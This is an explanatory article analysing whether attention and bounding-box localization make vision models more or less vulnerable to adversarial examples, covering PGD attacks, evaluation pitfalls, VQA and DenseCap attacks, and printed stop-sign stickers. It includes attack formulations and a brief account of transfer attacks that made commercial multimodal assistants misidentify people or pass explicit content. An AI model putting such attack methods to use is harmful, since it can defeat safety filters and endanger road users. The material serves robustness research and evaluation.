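# Whether attention and bounding-box localization make vision systems more or less vulnerable to adversarial examples

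## What the question asks and the terms needed to answer it

Adversarial examples are inputs deliberately altered to make a machine learning model give a wrong output. Researchers have studied them mostly in image classifiers, which return one label for a whole picture. Many vision systems do more. An object detector returns a label and a bounding box (a rectangle around the object) for each object it finds. Other systems use attention, a mechanism that gives some regions of the image more influence on the output than others, or pass the image through several modules in turn. Researchers have attacked systems with these additions since at least 2017. Whether the additions make a system easier or harder to fool than a plain classifier depends on what the attacker wants and on what "vulnerable" means.

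In a photograph of a street corner, a stop sign stands on the right. A classifier labels the whole image "stop sign". A detector returns four coordinates that define a box around the sign, the label "stop sign" and a confidence score, and does the same for each car and pedestrian. A visual question-answering model takes the photograph and a question, such as "What colour is the sign on the right?", gives most weight to the region around the sign, and answers "red". If someone changes the pixels, the classifier can fail only by returning a wrong label. The detector can also miss the sign, put the box in the wrong place or detect a second sign on a blank wall. The question-answering model can give most weight to the wrong region, or give it to the right one and still answer wrongly.

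### What the attacker may do

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, use the broad definition above, under which any input designed to cause a mistake counts. Much of the literature uses a narrower definition, under which the input must be a slightly changed version of an image that the model had handled correctly. Under either definition, a claim about robustness needs a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*).

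The attacker may want any wrong output (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). The attacker usually has a perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), which caps the change to each pixel. Image files commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each value by at most 8. With an adversarial patch, the attacker may instead put any content into a small region, as with a printed sticker, but may not change the rest of the image.

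Pixel budgets are somewhat artificial. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a person who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or cover it with a bag, without knowing any machine learning. Carlini and colleagues accept that the budget matches real threats poorly, but defend it by arguing that a model that fails under tiny pixel changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks too.

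A white-box attacker knows the model's structure and weights and can compute its gradients, which measure how the output would respond to a small change in each pixel. A black-box attacker has no such access but can try a transfer attack, which means computing the altered image on a model they do have and then using it against the target. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) computed altered images on publicly available versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The images fooled commercial systems whose weights the researchers had never seen, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In hundreds of attempts to make six such models misidentify a person or let explicit content through, the success rates ranged from 22% to 100%.

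### How an attack works

Let $x$ be the image, $y$ the correct label, $\theta$ the model's weights and $L$ the loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. The attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon ,$$

where $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value. No formula gives the answer for a neural network, so attackers approximate it. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the step

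$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\!\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which to change each pixel value to raise the loss. The attack moves every value by a small amount $\alpha$ in that direction, and the projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ brings any value that has left the budget back within it. For a patch, the same step applies only to the pixels inside it, and the projection only keeps the colours valid. For a detector, the attacker only has to replace the loss with one that also covers boxes, so the method carries over easily from classifiers to larger systems.

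The same formula yields the main defence. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed choosing the weights that do best against the worst perturbation:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Adversarial training runs PGD against the model throughout training and teaches it the right label for each altered image. The measure of success is robust accuracy, the share of images that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Robust accuracy depends on how much the attacker knows about the model. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues' best model had a robust accuracy of 46% against white-box PGD and 64% against black-box and transfer attacks.

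### Why stopping a weak attack proves little

Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy. When an attack fails, there may be no adversarial example within the budget, or there may be one that the attack did not find, and the score is the same in both cases.

Attacks often fail because of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but the model's gradients don't lead the attacker to them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single machine learning conference and found that seven depended on a form of this effect. They broke six completely and one partially. Signs of masking include black-box attacks doing better than white-box ones and a larger budget failing to raise the success rate.

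Testing a model with a single attack can greatly overestimate its robustness. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) report that one defended CIFAR-10 model kept 89.48% accuracy under a gradient attack that used the ordinary classification loss, but 0% under a similar attack with a different loss. They describe one possible cause. If the model gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the ordinary loss becomes so small that finite-precision arithmetic rounds it to zero, leaving the attack without a direction in which to change the image.

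Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, one of which uses no gradients. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. For all but one of 49 defended models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 of them the gap exceeded ten percentage points. Croce and Hein present it as a minimal test. An adaptive attack goes further because it is designed with full knowledge of the particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented 13 published defences, almost all of which had already withstood adaptive attacks by their creators. No single strategy would have worked on all 13, and they conclude that this kind of testing cannot be automated.

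In detectors and attention models, a crop or a hard choice among candidate boxes can interrupt the gradient, just as a deliberate defence does. If a projected gradient descent (PGD) attack works less well on such a system than on a classifier, researchers need to rule out gradient masking before they attribute the difference to the boxes.

### Boxes, and how to score them

Detectors and classifiers share much of their architecture. In a typical detector, such as those in *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026), a backbone network pretrained on image classification turns pixels into features, and a detection head turns the features into boxes and labels. Some detectors split detection into two stages. In Faster R-CNN, a widely used example, a region proposal network suggests regions that may contain an object, and a second stage labels each region and adjusts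 its box.

Because the backbone is shared, a detector can fail for reasons unrelated to bounding boxes. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of models that take in both images and text, traces many of their visual weaknesses to their pretrained image encoders. Robustness may also carry over from the encoder. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes a method that trains CLIP's image encoder adversarially so that every system built on it becomes more robust.

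Scoring a detector requires checking how well its boxes fit as well as whether its labels are correct, since a box may be slightly off. The usual measure of fit is intersection over union, which is the area the predicted and true boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose the true box around the stop sign is 100 pixels square and the detector draws one of the same size 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 80 × 100 = 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the intersection over union is 0.67. If the predicted box is 40 pixels too far to the right, the value drops to 6,000 / 14,000, or 0.43.

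To compute average precision (AP), one goes through the predicted boxes from most to least confident, tracking precision (the share of predictions so far that are correct) and recall (the share of true objects found so far), and then averages precision over the range of recall. AP50 counts a box as correct at an overlap of 0.5, so the first of the two shifted boxes passes and the second fails. As *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) explains, the stricter score for COCO, a standard detection dataset with 80 categories, averages over ten overlap thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. The box with an overlap of 0.67 passes four of them. Averaging over classes as well gives mean average precision (mAP).

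An attack that shifts boxes by 20 pixels would therefore leave AP50 unchanged but substantially lower the COCO score. A 30-point drop in mAP also does not represent the same amount of harm as a 30-point drop in classification accuracy, so detectors and classifiers are hard to compare directly.

### Attention as a weighted average

A transformer, the kind of network in which attention does most of the work, represents an image as a set of tokens, each a vector that stands for one patch or one location. Every token yields three further vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the network compares its query $q$ with the key $k_i$ of each token, which gives a score $s_i = q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the vectors. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and the output is the average of the values $v_i$ under those weights:

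$$a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_i a_i v_i .$$

With three tokens and scores of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the lowest-scoring token still contributes 9% of the result. Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so this kind of attention can reduce a region's influence but not remove it. Because the weights sum to one, raising one token's score lowers the weights of all the others, and patch attacks on attention exploit this effect.

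### Two intuitions that point in opposite directions

On one view, localization should make a system less vulnerable. A system that first finds the stop sign and then examines only that part of the image discards the background, along with any perturbation an attacker hid there. If the box moves by a few pixels or changes size, a perturbation inside it also lands in a different place on the network's input, and a finely tuned one may stop working.

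The attacked pixels help determine where the box goes, so the attacker has some influence over what the system discards. Attackers also know how to make perturbations that survive shifts. Against defences that randomly transform the image, Athalye and colleagues average the gradient over many sampled transformations $t$, using the identity $\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_t[f(t(x))] = \mathbb{E}_t[\nabla f(t(x))]$, to look for a perturbation that works across the whole range of transformations. The need to survive shifts does not prevent an attack in principle, though it constrains the attacker and may require a larger perturbation budget.

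The opposing intuition comes from computer security, where the attack surface is the set of inputs, components and outputs through which an attacker can cause a failure, so adding parts enlarges it. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) compares the extra inputs of models that take both images and text to extra doors and windows in a house. Tramèr and colleagues' experience with complicated defences fits this intuition, since often only one or two components had to fail for the whole defence to fail. But an extra part helps an attacker only if it is easier to attack than the existing parts and attacking it achieves something the attacker wants, and the analogy doesn't show whether either condition holds.

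### Both stages or either stage

Some arithmetic shows how each intuition can be right. Suppose a detector proposes boxes in its first stage and labels them in its second. An attack fools the first stage 60% of the time and the second 50% of the time, independently.

Suppose an attacker can fool a detector's first stage, which proposes boxes, 60% of the time and its second stage, which labels them, 50% of the time, independently. To create a phantom stop sign on a blank wall, the attacker must fool both stages, which happens 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of the time. To make a real stop sign disappear, the attacker needs to fool only one, causing either a missing box or a wrong label. That attack fails only when both stages work correctly, which happens 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of the time, so it succeeds 80% of the time. Compared with a plain classifier that the same attacker fools 50% of the time, this detector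 is less vulnerable to phantom signs but more vulnerable to disappearing ones.

Real stages are unlikely to be independent, though, because they often use the same features, and an image that fools one may well fool the other. If the separate rates stay at 60% and 50%, the chance of fooling both can be anywhere from 10% to 50%, and the chance of fooling at least one anywhere from 60% to 100%. A white-box attacker can also change the rates themselves by adding the two stages' losses and following the gradient of the sum.

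He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Adversarial Example Defenses* on systems in which the attacker has to fool every component. In one experiment, they protected a CIFAR-10 classifier with three detectors of adversarial images. Adversarial examples made to evade one detector also evaded another between 18% and 96% of the time, depending on the pair. When they optimized against the classifier and all three detectors at once, the necessary perturbation (measured as the overall distance between the original and altered images) rose only from 0.11 to 0.18, still too small to see. In another experiment, requiring a group of classifiers to agree on handwritten digits raised the necessary perturbation by 81%. The extra components made attacks harder, but by much less than multiplying independent probabilities would suggest.

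### Three meanings of "more vulnerable"

The claim that attention or bounding-box localization makes a vision system more vulnerable can simply mean that an attack on such a system succeeds. One successful attack is enough to show this, but it does not show that these systems are more vulnerable than plain classifiers, because attacks on plain classifiers also succeed.

"More vulnerable" can also mean that adding attention or localization gives the attacker a new target, such as box coordinates to displace or attention weights to redirect. Evidence for this claim has to show that the attack causes the failure through the new component and not only through the backbone. A new target may still make no practical difference if the existing ones were easier to attack.

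It can also mean that the component lowers robustness with everything else held equal, including training, model size and budget. A designer choosing between two systems needs to know this, but it is by far the hardest to establish. Even "the same training" is hard to define. According to *LipSSD* (2026), adversarial training for detectors usually depends on a particular attack objective, budget and detection loss, and may not carry over to other attacks or architectures. For example, *AdROD* (2026), a paper on detectors for self-driving cars, compares two adversarially trained detectors, one trained on attacked stop signs and the other on attacked people, under a type of perturbation not used to train either. When the targets were stop signs, the detector trained on people did noticeably worse.

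The per-pixel budget can also change how systems rank on robustness. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) ranked ten defended classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and found that each changed rank by at least two places as the budget varied. A fair test of box-finding would have to train the same backbone adversarially twice, once with a classification head and once with a detection head, and attack each version at several budgets with attacks designed for that version.

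## The 2017 attacks on models with regions, attention and modules

By 2017 researchers knew that adversarial examples fool image classifiers. They disagreed about more complicated systems, partly over whether altered stop signs could also deceive detectors. In *Can you fool AI with adversarial examples on a visual Turing test?*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2017) attacked two models that answer questions about images, one built around attention and the other from modules. Their 2018 conference version, *Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism*, added a model that draws bounding boxes and writes a caption for each. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, and they concluded that attention, bounding-box localization and modular structure are all vulnerable. The experiments show that attacks on such systems succeed, but not whether the added structures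 made the attacks easier.

### The three models

*DenseCap* (Johnson, Karpathy and Li, 2015) combines object detection with captioning. Given a photograph, the model returns a set of boxes, each with a confidence score and a short phrase such as "red light". Its backbone, VGG-16, was pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs and turns the image into a grid of features. A localization layer scores 12 boxes of different shapes around each point of the grid, more than 17,000 for a typical image, and keeps 300 of the highest-scoring. For each of these, a recognition network condenses the features inside the box into 4,096 numbers and adjusts the box. A recurrent network then writes the caption word by word.

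Faster R-CNN rounds each proposed box to the feature grid, which stops gradients from reaching the box coordinates. In DenseCap, Johnson and colleagues replaced the rounding with smooth interpolation so that they could train the whole model at once. This also helps a white-box attacker, because a gradient computed on the captions can reach the pixels through both the features and the box positions.

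MCB, the model introduced in *Multimodal Compact Bilinear Pooling for Visual Question Answering and Visual Grounding* (Fukui, Park et al., 2016), won a 2016 competition in visual question answering. It uses ResNet-152, another pretrained ImageNet classifier, to extract image features and a recurrent network to encode the question. The model is named after its method of combining the two. Multiplying each of 2,048 image features by each of 2,048 question features would give about 4.2 million products, and connecting them to 3,000 possible answers would take 12.5 billion weights. MCB approximates the products with a list of 16,000 numbers.

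MCB combines image features with the question twice. It first does this at each location of the feature grid to compute an attention weight for that location. It then averages the features using these weights, much as a transformer does, except that the scores behind the weights come from a small convolutional network rather than from queries and keys. Finally, MCB combines the averaged features with the question, and a classifier chooses one of the 3,000 most frequent answers in the training data.

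*Learning to Reason* (Hu, Andreas and colleagues, 2017) describes N2NMN (end-to-end module networks), which builds a different network of modules for each question. To answer "What colour is the traffic light?", it might run a *find* module, which produces an attention map over the image, and then a *describe* module, which averages the image features, weighted by the map, and picks an answer. Other modules shift a map to a neighbouring region, intersect two maps or compare the image features they highlight. The *count* module receives an attention map but no image features, so an attacker who wants a wrong count has to change the map.

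N2NMN chooses its modules from the question alone, so altered pixels can change what the modules compute but not which modules run. With the same ResNet-152 features, N2NMN scored 64.9% on a standard question-answering test and MCB scored 64.7%, so the two models are reasonable to compare. However, the copy of MCB that Xu and colleagues attacked was trained on an extra dataset.

### Changing the captions and keeping the boxes

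The attack on DenseCap replaces the captions of the model's bounding boxes but leaves the boxes in place. DenseCap's training loss suits this attack because it scores boxes and captions separately. Four of its terms, each with a weight of 0.1, measure errors in the positions and confidences of the boxes, which the model predicts once in the localization layer and again in the recognition network. A fifth term, with a weight of 1, measures errors in the captions. An attacker can treat the boxes predicted on the clean image as correct, assign the target caption to each one, and change the pixels to lower the loss. The caption term then moves the text towards the target, while the other four penalize changes to the boxes.

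Xu and colleagues report a success rate above 90%. Since the attack was meant to preserve the boxes, its success shows that finding the right region does not protect the description of that region. It doesn't show that the attack deceived the localization layer. The output would still have a box around the traffic light, but with a false caption. Making the traffic light disappear from the output, or moving its box, would take a different objective.

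Most of DenseCap's errors on clean images came from localization rather than captioning. It scored 5.39 on a measure that requires both a well-placed box and an accurate caption, and 27.03 when Johnson and colleagues supplied the true boxes. The attack succeeded without exploiting the model's weakness in localization.

### The objective for a question and a target answer

For question answering, the attacker picks a question and a wrong answer, then looks for a small change to the image that makes the model give that answer. In one example from Xu and colleagues, the question is about the colour of a traffic light, the correct answer is "green" and the target is "red".

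Let $x_0$ be the original image, $x$ the altered one, $p(A)$ the probability the model gives to answer $A$, $A^*$ the target answer and $\hat A$ the answer the model currently prefers. The attack minimizes

$$-\log p(A^*) \;+\; \lambda_1\,\mathbf{1}[\hat A \ne A^*]\,\big(\tau + \log p(\hat A)\big) \;+\; \lambda_2 \max\!\big(0,\; d(x,x_0) - B + m\big).$$

The term $-\log p(A^*)$ falls as "red" becomes more probable. The middle term applies only while the model's top answer is something else, and it falls as that answer becomes less probable. The constant $\tau$, the logarithm of the number of answers (about 8), only keeps the middle term from going negative. The last term enforces the budget $B$ of 20 on $d$, the root-mean-square difference between the two images. With a safety margin $m$ of 2, the penalty is zero up to a distance of 18 and rises steeply after that.

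Suppose the model gives "green" a probability of 0.80 and "red" 0.05. With $\lambda_1 = 1$, the value Xu and colleagues used, the two answer terms add up to $\log(0.80/0.05)$ plus a constant. That logarithm is the difference between the two answers' scores before softmax. This difference keeps a useful gradient even when the model is almost certain of its answer, which avoids the rounding problem Croce and Hein found in attacks on the ordinary classification loss.

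The answer terms are equivalent to the best loss in an earlier attack by Carlini and Wagner, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). The budget term differs because Carlini and Wagner's attack always penalizes larger changes, whereas Xu and colleagues treated every image within the budget as equally good, reasoning that people would not notice the difference. They ran up to 1,000 gradient steps from each of several random starting points near the original image. On rare targets, their attack did roughly one or two percentage points better than the older one.

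### Results on the question-answering models

Xu and colleagues built several sets of targets. For the smallest, they drew 100 photographs at random and, for each, chose by hand a question that both models answered correctly and a wrong answer that still made sense. For two larger sets, they took 3,000 frequent question-answer pairs and 3,000 rare ones from the data and tried each pair on the same five images, whether or not the question suited the image. The last set paired 100 questions with answers of the wrong kind. The ranges in the table are across the five images.

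| Targets | Attempts per model | Success on MCB | Success on N2NMN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked plausible answers | 100 | 100% | 100% |
| Frequent question-answer pairs | 15,000 | 98.1–98.2% | 98.4–98.5% |
| Rare question-answer pairs | 15,000 | 91.2–92.1% | 90.0–93.8% |
| Answers that do not fit the question | 500 | 7.8% | 4.6% |

For frequent and rare pairs combined, the attack success rate is 94 to 96% on both models. These figures are slightly too low because the scoring required an exact match, so an answer of "left" when the target was "to left" counted as a failed attack.

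The choice of image had little effect on whether an attack worked. About 98% of the frequent pairs worked on all five images, and most of the rest worked on none. Xu and colleagues also tried ten question-answer pairs on 5,000 images each. The five frequent pairs worked every time on both models. For one rare pair, no altered image made MCB answer "playing wii" when asked why a girl is standing in a room with an object in each hand. For another, N2NMN answered "japan" to "Who manufactured this plane?" on only one altered image, and it answered "china" on most of the others.

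Attacks with plausible targets succeeded about equally often on the two models, but N2NMN usually gave the target answer a lower probability than MCB did, especially for rare pairs. The 2017 version presented this as a sign that modular models are slightly more resilient. The advantage is small, since almost every altered image in the hand-picked set pushed the target's probability above 0.7 on both models. On rare pairs, N2NMN was harder to fool than MCB on two of the five images and easier on the other three. By 2018, the abstract listed "compositional internal structures" among the things that are vulnerable.

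### What happened to the attention maps

Both question-answering models produce attention maps, so Xu and colleagues could see which parts of the image had the most weight before and after an attack. They displayed maps for three photographs from the hand-picked set. In one, both models gave most weight to a stop sign in the clean image. After the attack, the weight moved to a nearby street-name sign, and the models answered that the traffic sign was a one-way sign, perhaps because street-name signs and one-way signs are both long rectangular metal plates. In most of the displayed cases, the weight moved away from the region that held the evidence.

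Xu and colleagues inferred that the attack fools both the attention component and the part that chooses the answer. That is plausible, but three photographs are little evidence, and the change in the attention map may not have caused the wrong answer. The attack changes the backbone's features, from which the model computes both the attention weights and the answer, so the answer might have changed even with the original weights. One could test this by fixing the attention map at its clean values and running the attack again. If the success rate fell sharply, attention would be a target in its own right; otherwise, the change in the map would be mostly a side effect. N2NMN's *count* questions are an exception, because their answers depend on the image only through the map.

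### Targets that do not fit the question

The attack almost always failed when the target answer was the wrong kind for the question, such as a colour for a question beginning "How many". Xu and colleagues attribute this to a language prior, the model's tendency to favour answers that usually go with a question, whatever the image contains.

They examined the effect by asking "What sport is this?" about 5,000 ordinary images and counting how often each answer came up. They then attacked a single image, using each answer in turn as the target. Every answer that had come up at least once could be forced with a probability above about 0.1, and more frequent answers tended to reach higher probabilities. N2NMN gave a narrower range of answers than MCB, which sometimes gave answers that were not sports. This fits N2NMN's design, in which the question determines which modules run, and would explain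 why it resisted ill-fitting targets somewhat better.

The rates of 7.8% and 4.6% correspond to 39 and 23 successes in 500 attempts. The 500 attempts were 100 targets tried on five images each, and elsewhere a target tended to work on all five images or on none. If that was also true here, the difference is about three targets out of 100, which is weak evidence that modules help.

Chaturvedi and Garain (2019), in *Mimic and Fool*, later re-ran the attack on N2NMN. For each question about a photograph, they recorded N2NMN's answer, then altered a second, unrelated photograph until the model gave the same answer to the same question. Every target therefore fitted its question, and the attack succeeded 100% of the time.

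### Robustness or indifference to the image

The 4.6% figure is weak evidence of robustness, because a question about number largely rules out "silver" whatever the image shows. Similarly, a classifier with ten classes cannot output an eleventh, but that does not make it robust. An attacker who wants a car to run a red light needs only a plausible wrong answer such as "green", and plausible wrong answers worked every time in the hand-picked set.

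Other research suggests that question-answering models of this period often made little use of the image. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, found that "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is" in a popular dataset. A model given only the question scored 48.21%, compared with 60.36% for MCB. When they tested MCB on a new dataset that pairs each question with two similar images and two different answers, its score fell to 54.22%. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017) describes models that overwhelmingly answer "2" to "how many" questions and "white" to questions about colour. Chaturvedi and Garain found similar behaviour in N2NMN, which gave the same answer for a completely blank image as for the real photograph in 1,707 of 5,208 cases, about a third.

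Low attack success is useful only if the model also changes its answer when the scene really changes. A model that always answers "2" is unaffected by changed pixels, but it cannot count. N2NMN and MCB did use the image to some extent, since changing the pixels could move their answers to plausible targets. The language prior limits which wrong answers an attacker can produce, but it offers little protection against the plausible ones.

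The 4.6% also comes from a targeted attack, so it does not measure how often the same images pushed the model into some other mistake. Athalye and colleagues point out that targeted examples are harder to produce, so a defender who claims robustness should show that untargeted attacks fail as well. Xu and colleagues avoided untargeted attacks because a "wrong" answer might only be a synonym of the right one. That is a fair objection to counting every changed answer as harmful, but it leaves the models' robustness to ordinary mistakes unmeasured. A better attack might also have reached some of the ill-fitting targets.

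### How large the changes were

All the attacks were white-box. They were also digital, meaning that the attacker edited the image file directly and didn't have to print anything or account for a camera. None of the models had any defence.

Xu and colleagues used pixel values from 0 to 255, so their budget of 20, which limits the root-mean-square difference, allows a typical change of about 8% of the full range. It can't be compared directly with the budget of 8/255 that is common today, which limits the change to each value. If every value changes by exactly 8, the root-mean-square difference is also 8, so any image within the modern budget would be well within theirs. But an image within their budget can exceed the modern one, because 20 is two and a half times as large and the attacker can change some values more than others, for instance by changing 1% of them by 200 each and leaving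 the rest alone.

The attack does not seem to need such a large budget. When Chaturvedi and Garain repeated it on N2NMN, they measured an average signal-to-noise ratio of 33.8 decibels, which corresponds to a root-mean-square difference of about 5. The large budget therefore probably does not explain the result, although some individual attacks may have depended on it.

### Comparing the results with plain classifiers

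Xu and colleagues report no attack on a plain classifier for comparison. The nearest substitute is *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), by Liu, Chen and colleagues, which shares three authors with Xu and colleagues' paper. Liu, Chen and colleagues attacked ResNet-152, the backbone used in MCB and N2NMN, and measured distance in the same way. All 100 of their altered images received the target label, at an average distance of 23. Carlini and Wagner had also reached 100% on an ImageNet classifier. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) tested 18 ImageNet classifiers and reports targeted success close to 100% on nearly all of them.

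Undefended models of either kind fail almost completely under attack, so these results cannot show which kind is more vulnerable. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of defended classifiers, includes an undefended CIFAR-10 model whose accuracy drops from 94.78% to 0.0% under attack, a score that no added component could make worse. To detect a difference, researchers would need either to test adversarially trained models or to record the smallest change that fools each model, and the attack by Xu and colleagues does not look for the smallest change.

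Their transfer experiment gives better evidence of where the weakness lies. Of 100 images altered to fool MCB, 79 also made N2NMN give the target answer, and 60 of 100 images altered to fool N2NMN also worked on MCB. Targeted attacks rarely transfer between plain classifiers. When Liu and colleagues attacked a single network, another network gave the target label to at most 4% of the images, even when both were versions of ResNet. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the backbone that MCB and N2NMN share. A question also has fewer plausible answers than the 1,000 ImageNet classes, which probably made it easier to get the target answer from both models. But the two models have very different attention and reasoning components, so an attack that depended mainly on the peculiarities of one should not have transferred so well.

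Chaturvedi and Garain went further by attacking only the backbone. They started from a blank image and changed it until its features nearly matched those of a chosen photograph. The result looked like noise, yet N2NMN answered questions about it as it did for the photograph 87.1% of the time, excluding questions for which the blank image already gave the same answer. The attention maps and modules did not prevent this because they work only from the features. When the starting point was an ordinary photograph that had to keep its appearance, the method succeeded 72.8% of the time, with changes about twice as large as those in the attack on the whole model. Attacking the whole model is clearly more efficient, perhaps because the later components add weaknesses of their own, or just because matching every feature is harder than changing one answer.

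The same experiments include two captioning models: Show and Tell, which has no attention, and Show, Attend and Tell, which has it. Attacks that match features worked better on the model with attention (81.0% against 74.0%), but attacks designed for each model worked better on the one without it (95.1%, against 77.1% and 82.1% for two methods on the model with attention). The two models have different backbones, and the attacks also differed, so neither result is much evidence about the effect of attention.

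A cleaner comparison was possible in 2017. Fukui and colleagues had trained MCB on the same data and backbone with and without attention, and reported accuracies of 62.50% with it and 59.83% without. Attacking both versions with the same targets and recording how large a change each attack needed would have directly measured the effect of attention on vulnerability, at least for undefended models.

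## Whether searching for a bounding box defeats printed attacks

The attacks on DenseCap and the question-answering models altered image files directly. An attacker trying to fool a car would more plausibly alter a road sign, which the camera sees from many distances and angles. In 2017 two research groups disagreed about whether altering a sign could fool an object detector. One group had fooled a classifier with stickers on a stop sign. The other found that standard detectors still recognized the same sign, and argued that the detectors' search for their own bounding boxes was a likely reason. By the end of the year, both groups had printed patterns that made detectors miss stop signs.

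### The stickers that fooled a classifier

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, attacked two road-sign classifiers of their own. LISA-CNN, trained on American signs, was 91% accurate, and GTSRB-CNN, trained mostly on German signs, was 95.7% accurate. They tried to make each classifier classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign by adding a few black and white stickers that look like graffiti.

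A pattern computed from one photograph often stops working when the camera moves, so they optimized a single pattern over many views at once. In simplified form, the attack solves

$$\min_{\delta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[J\big(f(t(x+M\delta)),\,y^*\big)\Big] + \lambda\,\|M\delta\| .$$

Here $t$ is a viewing condition drawn at random from a set $T$, and the mask $M$ confines the pattern $\delta$ to the stickers. The loss $J$ falls as the classifier $f$'s confidence in the target label $y^*$ rises, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for large changes. The attack follows the gradient averaged over many sampled views, as in Athalye and colleagues' attacks on randomized defences. For these views, Eykholt and colleagues used real photographs taken from different distances and angles, and added artificial crops and brightness changes. They also included a term that penalized colours a printer cannot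 reproduce.

Researchers photographed a stickered sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. LISA-CNN classified it as "Speed Limit 45" in every photograph and in 84.8% of the frames sampled from a moving car. GTSRB-CNN gave the attack's target label in 80% of the photographs and 87.5% of the frames. But the researchers cropped each image to the sign by hand before classification at 32 × 32 pixels, whereas a detector in a car would have to locate the sign on its own.

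### The argument from imprecise boxes

Lu, Sibai and colleagues had already tested printed, altered stop signs in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017). They attacked YOLO, a detector that predicts boxes and labels in a single pass. From half a metre, YOLO detected 29% of the signs altered by one of their attacks, compared with 65% of the unaltered ones. From a metre and a half, the figures were 27% and 28%, so the attack had almost no effect. They computed each pattern from a single image, without optimizing it over multiple views, and asked whether any pattern could work from most viewpoints.

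The stickers seemed to be such a pattern. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) therefore tested YOLO and Faster R-CNN on Eykholt and colleagues' images and videos. Both detectors found the sign in all the published photographs, and in the videos they detected altered signs about as well as real ones.

Lu and colleagues attributed this to differences between a hand-made crop and a detector's box. An exact crop, resized to a standard size, removes most of the variation in distance and angle before the classifier sees the sign. A detector places its boxes imprecisely, so the pattern has to work at many positions and sizes within the box. A detector also has more pixels to use, since each YOLO prediction draws on a region of at least 64 × 64. Finally, it can use the sign's surroundings. Their earlier experiment supports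 this, since cropping unaltered photographs to the sign lowered YOLO's detection rate from 30% to 11%.

An imprecise box can shift or shrink a printed attack in the classifier's input. Suppose a sign is 160 pixels square in the photograph and has a sticker 40 pixels wide, 40 pixels from its left edge. Resizing an exact crop to 32 × 32 shrinks it by a factor of five, so the sticker covers columns 8 to 16. If the box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the left, the sticker covers columns 12 to 20, and only half of it is where the attacker intended. If the box is centred on the sign but 200 pixels square, the sticker covers columns 9.6 to 16 and loses a fifth of its width. Both boxes would count as correct at AP50, with overlaps of 0.78 and 0.64. LISA-CNN's last layer has separate weights for each position, so a shift like this can change the pattern's effect.

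The experiment could not establish that this was why the detectors resisted the stickers. Eykholt and colleagues had optimized the stickers against their own small classifiers, and YOLO and Faster R-CNN are different networks trained on different data. Running the detectors on the same videos was therefore a transfer attack, and Liu and colleagues had found that targeted attacks rarely transfer even between plain classifiers. The stickers might have failed just as badly on another classifier with perfect crops. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet shown a printed pattern that fooled a detector.

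A better test of the mechanism is to use the same network and vary the crop. Eykholt and colleagues added such a test to the later version of their paper, using pseudo-random crops that contained at least most of the sign. LISA-CNN misclassified the sign 90% of the time, giving the target label 70% of the time. GTSRB-CNN misclassified it 100% of the time, giving the target label 60% of the time. Shifting the box made the target label harder to get, but the classifiers still rarely recognized the stop sign. The attack's optimization included random crops, so these figures apply to an attacker who has prepared for imprecise boxes.

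### Patterns made for detectors

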